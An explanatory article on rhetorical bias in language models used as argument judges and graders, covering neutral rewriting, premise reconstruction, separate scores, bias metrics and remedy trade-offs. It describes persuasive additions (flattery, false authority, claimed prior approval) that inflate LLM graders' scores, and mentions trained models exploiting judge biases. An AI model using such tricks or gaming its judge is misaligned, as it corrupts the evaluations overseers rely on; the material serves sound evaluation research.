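# Reducing Rhetorical Bias in Language Models That Judge Arguments: Neutral Rewriting, Premise-Conclusion Reconstruction and Separate Scores

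## Argument judges, rhetorical bias and three remedies

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now often used to grade texts or pick the best one. A model that does this for arguments is an argument judge. Its verdicts should depend on the quality of the reasoning, but a confident or flattering version of an argument can score higher than a plain version with the same reasoning. Three remedies are simple enough to try with almost any model: rewriting arguments in a neutral style before giving them to the judge, making the judge list the premises and conclusion before it rates an argument, and asking for separate scores for persuasiveness and validity.

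### Rating one argument or choosing between two

In pointwise judging, also called absolute scoring, the model reads a single argument and scores it on a fixed scale. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 models score 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5 on whether each was a good opening speech for its side. In pairwise judging, the model reads two arguments and picks the better one or calls a tie. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, gave 13,952 pairs to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and asked which argument was better on one quality at a time, such as logic.

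Ocampo and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to convert pairwise verdicts into scores. The model gives each argument *i* a strength γᵢ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). An argument of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. Fitting the model estimates the strengths that best match all the verdicts together, and the arguments are ranked by those strengths.

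The rankings resembled human ones only moderately. On logic, the best model matched the human label in 53% of comparisons, while answering "A" every time would have matched 48%. Only one crowdworker labelled each pair, so some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human labels. Sternlicht and colleagues, who had 15 human raters for each speech, got a more favourable result. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, though the stronger models gave lower scores overall. Newer models have surpassed the ones in both experiments, so current judges may do better.

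The choice of format especially affects how much wording sways a judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one a judge had not preferred to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly (pairwise), and in about 9% when it scored each alone (pointwise). In a second test, when two answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, pointwise judges gave them identical scores at least 84% of the time, while pairwise judges almost never declared a tie. This suggests that pairwise judges flip more often because they pick a winner even between equals, when they have little except style to go on. These results don't prove that pointwise scoring is better, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would never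 flip either. The judges, two small open models and two much larger ones, were also not rating arguments.

Grading is the most familiar use of such judges. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests two models as graders of mathematics, programming and essay answers. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, human or model, decides which side is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, study debate as a way of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) examines models that evaluate research ideas, a task close to peer review. Some proposals would let models decide legal cases at first instance, and Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measure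 how far a better advocate sways such models.

Bias probably does the most damage when the judge's scores are used as a reward to train another model. Training adjusts that model so that its answers score higher, so a bias that would have shifted one student's mark by half a point becomes a way to raise the score. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that the trained model may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of improving its answers.

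### Validity, soundness and persuasiveness

Take a short letter to a local newspaper:

> Every serious economist knows the bus lanes are a triumph. Traffic on Main Street fell 12% in the year after they opened. Only someone who enjoys gridlock could deny that the lanes cut traffic.

The conclusion is that the lanes cut traffic. The only measurement given is the 12% fall, which does not establish that the lanes caused it. A ring road might have opened that spring, a large employer might have left town, or traffic might already have been falling by 12% a year. Any of these could explain the fall even if the lanes had no effect.

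The other two sentences add little support. Agreement among economists would be some evidence if the letter named a study or even an economist, but it names neither. The word "serious" also makes the claim hard to test, because any economist who disagrees can be dismissed as not serious. The remark about gridlock makes doubt embarrassing but gives no information about traffic. It also contains the conclusion, so deleting this sentence, the rudest in the letter, would delete the conclusion too.

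In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. As Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) put it in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, validity depends solely on structure, so an argument can be valid even if its premises are false. A valid argument with true premises is sound. By the standard of validity, the bus-lane letter and "Main Street has a bakery, so the lanes cut traffic" both fail, although the letter is plainly the better argument.

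For everyday arguments, it makes more sense to treat validity as a matter of degree, that is, how well the premises, if true, support the conclusion. The 12% fall supports the letter's conclusion a little. If the writer added that traffic on similar streets without bus lanes had stayed level, the support would be stronger, but still not proof. Adding the premise that nothing except the lanes could have caused the fall would make the letter strictly valid, but readers could then doubt that premise instead.

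Argumentation researchers work with a similar graded notion. Ocampo and colleagues asked their models about "logical quality", which covers whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. Relevance and sufficiency are close to graded validity, while acceptability is closer to the truth of the premises, and so to soundness. A judge that does well on logical quality may therefore be good at spotting doubtful premises but only average at spotting weak inferences.

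Persuasiveness, meaning how likely an argument is to convince its readers, can differ greatly from validity. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected 192 debates on British politics among 13 people and nine language-model set-ups. Crowdworkers compared excerpts for persuasiveness, and all nine model set-ups ranked above every human. Robinson and colleagues also ranked the debaters by wins under formal rules, which make a side lose if it concedes or withdraws its opening claim. A human came first in that ranking, and the two systems that the crowd found most persuasive came thirteenth and fourteenth. Winning under these rules is a rough measure of reasoning well, since each model judged whether it had conceded, and one that rarely conceded would have an advantage.

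Rhetorical bias is a change in a judge's validity rating caused by a change in wording that doesn't alter the premises, the conclusion or the relation between them. Suppose a judge gives the letter 7 out of 10 for validity, but gives 4 to a plain version with the same content. The three extra points are rhetorical bias. A higher score for *persuasiveness* would not be bias, because wording affects how many readers an argument convinces. Replacing "fell 12%" with "collapsed" alters a premise, so the validity rating should change, and that change is not bias either.

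Tripathi and colleagues use the broader term "distracted evaluation" for any case where a feature irrelevant to the stated criterion changes the verdict. Rhetorical bias is the case where the criterion is validity and the feature is wording. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language similarly inflated the scores that judges gave to incorrect mathematical solutions.

### What each remedy does

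In neutral rewriting, a model called the rewriter is instructed to restate the letter in one plain style and keep every premise and the conclusion. The result might be "Economists consider the bus lanes a success. Traffic on Main Street fell 12% in the year after they opened. The lanes cut traffic." The judge rates this version and never sees the original, so a loaded phrase can affect the rating only if the rewriter keeps it. The rewriter may introduce its own errors, for instance when it has to interpret "every serious economist" as either all economists or most of them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes a related experiment on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. A separate model rewrote the competing answers in one shared style (attractive or humorous, rather than neutral), and self-preference shrank but did not disappear.

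Structure-first prompting keeps the letter's original wording but changes what the judge has to write. The judge is told to reconstruct the argument as a numbered list of premises, including unstated ones, and a conclusion before giving a rating. A good reconstruction of the letter would include the unstated premise that nothing else explains the fall in traffic. The judge can then base its rating on how believable that premise is and not on the letter's tone. This remedy is meant to block the influence of wording after the judge reads the letter but before it gives a rating. In principle, it lets more of that influence through than neutral rewriting does, because the judge still sees the loaded phrases while writing the list.

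Separate scoring changes only the output. The judge reads the original letter and returns two scores, one for how likely the letter is to convince its readers and one for how well its premises support its conclusion. This is meant to let the prose affect the persuasiveness score but not the validity score. A single overall rating, like the one Sternlicht and colleagues asked for, mixes strength of argument with style and tone, so their effects can't be separated afterwards. The two scores may still not be independent, since a good general impression can raise both (the halo effect). More detailed scoring can also introduce new errors. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), strong models agreed well with human raters on one overall grade but were consistently too harsh on some separate traits, such as grammar.

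Because the remedies act at different points, nothing prevents an evaluator from using more than one of them on the same argument.

### Wrong ratings that rhetoric does not explain

A judge can misrate an argument that contains no rhetoric, often because the conclusion is believable. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" has a false conclusion but is valid, provided there are any canines. Judging the first valid and the second invalid because of what one knows about dogs is a content effect.

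Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 such syllogisms and found the effect in models from several families. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid syllogism with a true conclusion in the test set, but only 61% of the valid ones with a false conclusion. They measured the effect as the average difference in accuracy between cases where believability points to the right answer and cases where it points to the wrong one, so 0 means no effect. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35 without step-by-step reasoning and 0.10 with it. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that some models are barely affected. When logic and belief conflicted, accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 31.6 points lower for Llama 3.3 70B.

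Neutral rewriting can't help here, because these syllogisms are already plainly worded. Structure-first prompting looks more promising because step-by-step reasoning helped so much, although listing premises isn't the same as reasoning from them. It is harder to predict whether separate scoring would help. A believable conclusion makes an argument more persuasive, so the persuasiveness score might absorb some of the effect, but this isn't guaranteed.

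The effect of a judge's prior opinion is similar to the content effect, but it arises when the question is open or contested and the model leans to one side before reading any argument. A model that favors bus lanes might score the letter generously however it is worded. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tests for such leanings by having judges evaluate a bare "Yes" or "No" without arguments. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for its answer before and after a debate. GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90% correct, so it already had most of its right answers before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

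Rewriting the letter does not hide which side it is on, so the judge's leaning towards one side would probably remain. That leaning could also affect a reconstruction, if the judge supplied sensible unstated premises for the side it favoured and silly ones for the other. Bad ratings alone don't show whether a leaning caused them. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), models read arguments that earlier studies had classed as strong or weak, and most of the models' assessments did not consistently match those classes. The models' opinions may have influenced these assessments, or the models may have been unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

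A change of style seems least likely to help when a judge misgrades an argument because it cannot follow the reasoning. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four leading models of the time grade 224 mathematics answers by real high-school students. Even the best model was off by two points or more on 26% of them, while a second human marker, who checked 50 of the answers, never differed from the first by that much. Mao and colleagues then rewrote 72 answers that a judge had badly misgraded, putting them in a standard format and preserving the logic. After the rewrite, 89% of the grades were still off by at least two points. Because all 72 answers were chosen for having been misgraded, grading them again without a rewrite might also have corrected a few.

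In an ordinary argument, such as a letter about bus lanes, it is harder than in mathematics marked against a rubric to tell whether a judge was misled by rhetoric or couldn't follow the reasoning. *ArgBench* (2026) lists difficulty with emotional language among the main sources of error when models reason step by step about arguments. A neutral rewrite might reduce those errors by making the argument easier to follow. If the judge can't follow the reasoning itself, its reconstruction will probably be wrong too, but a person can read the listed premises and conclusion and see which step is wrong.

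## Measuring rhetorical bias and the cost of a remedy

Any remedy for rhetorical bias can introduce new errors. A rewriter may drop a premise, and a judge that has learned to ignore style may also ignore flaws in reasoning. An evaluator therefore needs to measure how much wording changes the judge's validity ratings and whether the judge still gives bad reasoning lower ratings. Both tests require arguments for which the evaluator already knows how the ratings should compare.

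### Five versions of each argument

The simplest way to get such a set is to write each argument in several versions. The versions below start from a better letter, which compares Main Street with other streets, because the reasoning in the bus-lane letter is already too weak to make much worse.

| Version | Text | What the validity rating should do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Traffic on Main Street fell 12% in the year after the bus lanes opened. On similar streets without bus lanes it stayed level. So the lanes cut traffic. | Serve as the reference |
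| Paraphrase control | In the year after Main Street got its bus lanes, traffic there dropped by 12%, with no change on comparable streets that had none. The lanes therefore reduced traffic. | Stay the same |
| Style-only variant | Let us be perfectly clear, once and for all. Traffic on Main Street fell 12% in the year after the bus lanes opened. On similar streets without bus lanes it stayed level. So the lanes cut traffic. | Stay the same |
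| Flawed | Traffic on Main Street fell 12% in the year after the bus lanes opened. On similar streets without bus lanes it fell 12% too. So the lanes cut traffic. | Drop |
| Flawed, in confident wording | Let us be perfectly clear, once and for all. Traffic on Main Street fell 12% in the year after the bus lanes opened. On similar streets without bus lanes it fell 12% too. So the lanes cut traffic. | Drop just as far |

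The flawed version replaces "stayed level" with just three words, "fell 12% too". The argument then fails, because traffic fell just as much where there were no bus lanes. A judge that rates the plain and flawed versions the same has missed the flaw, and neutral rewriting will not fix that.

SciStyleBench, the test set behind *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, follows the same plan on a much larger scale. It starts from 600 research ideas taken from papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the variants, and human annotators confirmed that most of a sample of the restyled ones kept their substance. Each idea comes in 15 variants:

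- the original text, a paraphrase and a plain version
- five style-only variants, which are wordier, grander, more confident, or put more stress on novelty or on practical uses
- three variants with altered substance: "hollow" (persuasive but with the support removed), "flawed" (with a logical weakness) and "enriched" (with more substance)
- four mixtures, such as a flawed idea in confident wording or a hollow one with a grand vision

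The judge rates every variant in three settings: with no background literature, with a fixed set of papers from the idea's field, and with 50 papers retrieved for that idea. Each setting has 9,000 evaluations. Within a setting, all variants of an idea come with the same papers in the same order, so the papers can't explain a difference in ratings between two variants. The ratings cover novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. Rigor is the closest of these to validity, though a research idea is a proposal and not an argument with a conclusion.

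The paraphrase control needs care because how much rewording alone moves a score depends on the method of rewording. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of tests for social bias in language models, reworded the same 92 test items in two ways. Rewrites by a language model typically shifted the bias score by 0.005, while machine translation into another language and back shifted it by 0.019 to 0.030. A control made by back-translation could therefore make a real style effect look like noise. It seems safest to have one model write both the control and the style-only variants, with prompts that differ only in the requested style.

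Some noise comes from the judge itself. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated the same answer ten times at a setting that lets output vary between runs, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the judge's most frequent one. Comparing single ratings of each version would mix this variation with the effect of style, so an evaluator should either average several ratings or use a setting that makes the judge's ratings repeatable.

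### Style, substance and the two in conflict

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* turns the ratings into three metrics. Write J(x) for the score that the judge gives to version x. The Style Bias Index, or SBI, is meant to show how much style alone moves the scores:

SBI = average of | [J(styled) − J(plain)] − [J(paraphrase) − J(plain)] |

The index is the average of |J(styled) − J(paraphrase)| over ideas and the five rating dimensions, and lower is better. J(plain) also appears in the printed formula, once with each sign, so it cancels. If the paraphrase gets 6 and the confident version 7, the difference is 1 whether the plain version got 2 or 9.

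The formula does not subtract the effect of rewording, although it appears to. If a judge has no stylistic bias but its ratings vary randomly by a point in either direction, the absolute value makes every difference positive, so the judge's SBI is well above zero. A simple fix is to also compute the average of |J(paraphrase) − J(plain)| and check how far the SBI exceeds it.

The absolute value also hides the direction of score changes. A judge that always adds a point for confident wording gets the same SBI as one that adds a point half the time and deducts a point otherwise, although only the first rewards confidence on average. An evaluator who wants to know whether rhetoric raises scores on average should also report the signed average. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) keeps the direction visible by making a positive and a negative variant of the same answer for each of seven biases.

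The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) covers pairs in which one version has better substance: enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed.

SRR = share of these pairs in which J(better) > J(worse)

For the Adversarial Win Rate, or AWR, each pair sets a strong idea in plain wording against a weak idea in persuasive wording.

AWR = share of these pairs in which J(strong, plain) > J(weak, persuasive)

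Higher is better for both. Because the formulas use a strict ">", a tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gives everything a 7 scores 0 and not 0.5. Some of the results for direct judging, where the judge reads the idea with no remedy applied, look like this:

| Judge and setting | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four general-purpose judges, all settings | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
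| Qwen3.5-4B, no background | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.940 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no background | 0.487 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, retrieved papers | 0.202 | 0.400 | 0.420 |
| OpenReviewer, fixed set of papers | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A low SBI alone does not show that a judge is good, because a judge that hardly distinguishes anything also gets a low index. OpenReviewer, a small model fine-tuned to write peer reviews, has the lowest SBI in the table because of this problem, called score collapse. It did not score the better version higher in a single pair. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows a milder case. When it received retrieved papers, it recognised better substance only about half as often as before. Its SBI also fell by more than half, which could be mistaken for a successful remedy. Qwen3.5-4B reacts to style more than any other judge in the table, but it is also by far the best at recognising substance.

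Because ties count as failures, the average SRR of 0.504 in the first row may come from judges that often give both versions the same score but usually rank them correctly when the scores differ, rather than from guessing. Results also vary widely around that average. With no background, Llama-3.1-8B scored the better version higher in only 2% of pairs, far fewer than random scoring on a fine scale would produce. In the other pairs, it must have either tied the two versions or preferred the worse one.

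The SBI also includes some effects that aren't bias. Style changed the clarity scores most, by 1.185 on average, and clarity is supposed to depend on how a text is written. For an argument judge, it would be better to compute the index on the validity rating alone.

The average AWR is slightly higher than the average SRR. If persuasive wording regularly led judges to prefer weak ideas to strong ones, one would expect AWR to be lower. This suggests that these judges' main problem was failing to detect differences in substance at all, but it doesn't show that style is harmless, because the two metrics use different pairs. Style had a moderate effect on selection. When *Style Wins, Substance Loses* ranked all 600 ideas by score, restyling changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30.

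An easy extra check for collapse is the entropy of the judge's answers, which measures how evenly it uses the available options. If pᵢ is the share of items that get answer *i*, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A judge that always answers "valid" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that splits its answers evenly between "valid" and "invalid" has 1 bit. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports entropy because a judge that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent under any rewording. None of its 25 judges came close to collapse, and the lowest entropy on any task was 0.881 bits. High entropy doesn't prove that a judge is good, since random answers also have high entropy.

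Partial collapse is probably more common than total collapse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found scores bunched near the top of the scale, with many ties. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges' scores clustered towards the middle. If a remedy pushes scores closer together, the SBI falls automatically, so an evaluator should compare the spread of scores before and after the remedy.

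### Edits that should change the verdict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states a more general form of the point that a low SBI can be worthless. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality it is judging, and change its verdict when an edit alters that quality. The paper calls the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged *invariance*, and the share of meaningful edits that change it *sensitivity*.

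An evaluator has to report both invariance and sensitivity, because neither can be inferred from the other. A judge that always returns the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges average 0.5, so a single combined score doesn't distinguish them.

Chen and colleagues tested this on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, a quality close to validity. They used four kinds of scope edit, which make a claim cover more, and three kinds of strength edit, which make it more certain. For example, a scope edit could change "The lanes probably cut traffic on Main Street" to "The lanes probably cut traffic across the city", while a strength edit could delete "probably". They also made harmless edits, such as reordering clauses or changing the formatting.

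One language model made the edits, a model from another family checked them, and judges from further families rated the results. Three human annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences for whether the edit made a claim overreach, without knowing which sentence had been edited. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if most annotators agreed with the intended label, which left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones. The human labels are important because, if a model had decided which edits mattered, the judges could have scored well just by making the same mistakes as that model.

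The seven judges had an average invariance of 0.945 and an average sensitivity of 0.319, meaning they rarely reacted to cosmetic changes but missed about two thirds of the changes that made a claim overreach. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, detected 56% of these changes, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. The judges detected a strengthened quantifier ("some" turned into "all") 45% of the time, but a deleted hedge only 21% of the time. Most of the judges are small, inexpensive models. Stronger models may do better, but many people use small ones for bulk grading.

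To get these figures, Chen and colleagues asked every judge for a graded score and chose the cut-off themselves, so that each judge had an invariance of at least 0.90. Otherwise, a judge whose verdict changes after any small edit would have seemed good at detecting flaws. Remedies need the same precaution, because a new prompt that makes a judge catch more flaws but also react to more paraphrases may only have made it more sensitive to edits of any kind.

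SciStyleBench treats more confident wording as only a change of style, while Chen and colleagues treat a deleted hedge as a change in the claim. For judging validity, Chen and colleagues seem to be right. "The lanes certainly cut traffic" needs more support than "the lanes probably cut traffic", so a judge that rates the more certain version lower isn't biased, and the SBI would wrongly count the difference as bias. A style-only variant should therefore not make the premises or the conclusion more confident.

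Padding a sentence can change how much it claims. The model that made the edits lengthened sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which add a new claim. For 67% of the first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, most annotators thought the sentence differed from the original in how much it claimed. This fell to 11% after a filter removed such phrases. "Let us be perfectly clear" is suitable padding, unlike "as everyone knows", because it adds no claim about traffic.

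Chen and colleagues describe sensitivity as previously untested, but *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) had already reported a similar test on material closer to arguments. Dycke and Gurevych took nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing and broke the link between evidence and claim, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or by adding an unsupported result to a conclusion. For comparison, they made neutral edits, such as switching to British spelling. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews that AI systems wrote. A reviewer that doesn't react to broken reasoning could look very robust to rhetoric, and a test that varies only style would never reveal the problem.

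The software described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automatically generates some of these tests, including inverted answers, which should flip the verdict, and paraphrased, reformatted, longer and shorter answers, which should not.

### Whether rhetoric is the cause

A judge that accepts a flawed argument full of rhetoric might also have accepted it in plain wording. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of rhetoric from that of plausibility alone. They gave each judge an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They kept these fixed and varied only the explanation that came with the answer.

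The main set had 180 questions, 96 of them with wrong answers. When the answers came without an explanation, the 14 judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong ones. They rejected 29.7% when given a plain explanation and 28.6% when given a step-by-step rationale. Cai and colleagues then had a model rewrite the rationales using 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to authority. With these persuasive rewrites, the judges rejected an average of 29.9% of the wrong answers, about the same as with a plain explanation.

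Three language models also rated how much rhetoric each technique added to the explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between the amount of rhetoric and the drop in correct rejections was 0.00. In the version where the rewriter could see the image, threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered correct rejections by 15.2 percentage points, and packing the explanation with information, the least rhetorical, lowered them by 14.4.

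This is good evidence that a judge can be misled without rhetoric, but weaker evidence that rhetoric never matters. The ratings ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0 out of 5, so none of the techniques produced heavy rhetoric, and a wider range might have shown an effect. All the explanations supported the answer with details about the image, which may have left little for rhetoric to add. Judging an answer against an image is also a different task from judging whether premises support a conclusion.

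Two control conditions suggest that specific support for the answer at hand misled the judges. Empty text that sounded like an explanation but contained nothing specific made them slightly less likely to accept answers, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much less likely to. Neutral rewriting is designed to preserve that specific support.

The same comparison is easy to make for arguments by showing the judge each flawed argument in both plain and confident wording. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of the flawed arguments in plain wording and 42% in confident wording. Neutral rewriting could then remove at most about 2 percentage points of the error, and removing the other 40 would require a judge that reasons better. If the figures were 15% and 42%, confident wording would account for most of the error, and neutral rewriting would be well worth trying.

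#### A lower bar or worse eyesight

A judge may accept more wrong answers because it accepts all answers more readily, or because it has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these two causes. Cai and colleagues used two rates for this: *correct rejections*, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and *false rejections*, the share of right answers that it rejects.

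discriminability = z(correct rejections) − z(false rejections)

threshold = ½ [z(correct rejections) + z(false rejections)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. High discriminability means the judge separates right answers from wrong ones well. A low threshold means it accepts answers readily, whether or not they are right.

Without explanations, the judges averaged 42.4% correct rejections and 23.3% false rejections, which gives a discriminability of 0.54 and a threshold of −0.46. With plain explanations, the rates fell to 29.7% and 12.6%, which gives 0.61 and −0.84. The threshold therefore fell by 0.38, while discriminability rose by only 0.07. Cai and colleagues also calculated both measures for each judge separately and found a similar average threshold shift of −0.39. The average change in discriminability was +0.04,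 with an uncertainty range of −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest loss is still possible.

Overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rose even though it rejected fewer wrong answers. Evaluators should therefore report the error rates for good and bad arguments separately. The effect varied widely between judges, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers with explanations than without.

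The threshold can also move in the other direction. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that longer accounts of how an AI had checked its recommendation made some judges reject correct recommendations more often, although these judges still caught nearly every planted error.

The choice of remedy depends on whether the judge's leniency or its ability to tell good arguments from bad has changed, a point that *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes about language models in general. If the judge has become too lenient toward all arguments, raising the pass mark may be enough. If every argument gets the same boost, a ranking needs no correction, because the order stays the same. A higher pass mark won't help if the judge can no longer tell good arguments from bad, or if it boosts only arguments written in a very confident style.

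### Whether a remedy pays for its errors

Suppose the tests show that rhetoric really does mislead the judge, and that a remedy reduces the effect. The remedy might still not be worth using, because it also spoils some arguments that the judge would otherwise have rated correctly. A rough estimate of the balance needs six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| a | accuracy on plain arguments | 0.85 |
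| d | drop in accuracy where rhetoric opposes validity | 0.20 |
| r | share of arguments where rhetoric opposes validity | 0.30 or 0.10 |
| f | fraction of the drop that the remedy removes | 0.5 |
| c | share of arguments that the remedy corrupts | 0.05 |
| g | accuracy on corrupted arguments | 0.5 |

Rhetoric opposes validity when a bad argument is written persuasively or a good one is written badly. Without a remedy, the judge's accuracy is a − rd. A remedy that never corrupted anything would raise this to a − r(1 − f)d. Since the remedy does corrupt a share c of the arguments, the accuracy afterwards is:

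accuracy after = (1 − c)(a − r(1 − f)d) + cg

The numbers in the table are made up for illustration. If rhetoric opposes validity in 30% of arguments, accuracy is 0.85 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.79 before the remedy and 0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.804 after it, so the remedy helps a little. If rhetoric opposes validity in only 10% of arguments, the same remedy with the same judge lowers accuracy from 0.83 to 0.823.

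Setting the accuracies before and after equal gives the corruption rate at which the remedy breaks even:

break-even c = rfd / (a − r(1 − f)d − g)

The break-even corruption rate is 0.03 / 0.32, or about 9%, at r = 0.30. At r = 0.10 it is about 3%, so a rewriter can make very few errors. A remedy that corrupts 5% of arguments is worth using here only if rhetoric opposes validity in more than about 17% of them.

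An evaluator can estimate most of these quantities from the five versions. The quantity a is the share of pairs in which the judge puts the plain version above the flawed one. That share falls when the flawed version is replaced with its confident twin, and d is the size of the drop. Repeating both comparisons with the remedy gives an estimate of f, as long as the evaluator leaves out the corrupted arguments. To find c, people must compare the rewritten or reconstructed arguments with the originals.

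We can't estimate r from the test set, because the evaluator chose how many misleading versions to include. Estimating r requires labeling a sample of the arguments that the judge will actually evaluate. The value of r could be high for political advertising and low for student essays, where good reasoning and good writing probably tend to go together.

Because of that tendency, a remedy can also reduce accuracy in a way that the formula leaves out. When a good argument is also well written, a judge that rewards style gets the right answer partly by luck, and a remedy removes some of this benefit. Suppose that in another 30% of arguments, rhetoric agrees with validity and raises accuracy by 0.10, and that the remedy removes half of this boost as well. Accuracy at r = 0.30 then goes from 0.820 to 0.818, so the gain disappears. The remedy may still be worthwhile because it makes the judge's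 verdicts depend more on reasoning and less on prose, particularly if people are likely to start tailoring their writing to the judge.

The formula also assumes that corruption is equally likely in every argument. A rewriter has more to change in a heavily rhetorical text, so it probably makes more mistakes there. Whether this improves or worsens the result depends on the judge's original accuracy on those arguments. In the example that accuracy was only 0.65, so corruption can lower it less than it could on the other arguments.

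Gains of this size are hard to detect. If the remedy changes whether the judge is right on 10% of arguments, a trial needs about 2,000 arguments for a rise from 0.79 to 0.804 to be twice its standard error. A trial on 100 arguments could easily make a helpful remedy look harmful, or the reverse.

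## Instructing the judge to ignore rhetoric

The simplest way to reduce rhetorical bias is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to disregard persuasive language and rate only the reasoning. This needs no second model and adds almost no compute per judgment. It also leaves the argument's text unchanged, so it can't drop a premise the way a rewriter can.

More elaborate remedies should therefore have to outperform this instruction, not just a judge with no remedy. In the earlier made-up example, where rhetoric opposes validity in 30% of arguments, a remedy that removed half of rhetoric's effect but corrupted 5% of the arguments raised accuracy from 0.79 to 0.804. An instruction that removed only a quarter of the effect and corrupted nothing would raise it to 0.85 − 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.805. A rewriter that corrupted 5% of the arguments would therefore have to remove about twice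 as much of rhetoric's effect as the instruction to match its accuracy. This assumes that the instruction doesn't make the judge worse at rating plain arguments, which isn't guaranteed.

In most experiments, though, telling the judge to ignore rhetoric or style achieved little.

### Persuasive additions to faulty mathematics

*Can You Trick the Grader?* measures how much persuasion inflates grades and then tests whether an instruction removes the inflation. Its questions come from six mathematics benchmarks, 40 from one and up to 100 from each of the others. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation, and people checked that the reasoning could be followed. Fourteen judges, including four OpenAI models and open models from the Qwen and Llama families, then graded the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence of persuasion.

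There were seven kinds of additions. For each kind, the table covers 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, with four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Qwen 2.5). The last column averages all 24 changes, including decreases.

| Addition | What it does | Combinations where the score rose | Average rise in those | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims that the judge approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
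| Authority | Claims that an expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for a fair grade in return for effort | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Claims that approval fits the judge's role | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Flattery | Compliments the judge | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Pity | Pleads hardship and admits possible flaws | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

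The paper's average increases count only the combinations where the score rose, so a judge whose scores moved at random would also seem to reward persuasion. When the decreases are included, claims of majority support and appeals to pity lowered scores on average. GPT-4o's scores fell in 28 of its 42 combinations, and claims of majority support lowered them on all six benchmarks, by up to 6.5%.

A drop in score isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment, since the mathematics was the same with and without the addition. A judge that deducts points for a claim of popularity is still reacting to something irrelevant. Appeals to pity are a partial exception because they include an admission that the solution may have flaws, which a judge could reasonably treat as evidence.

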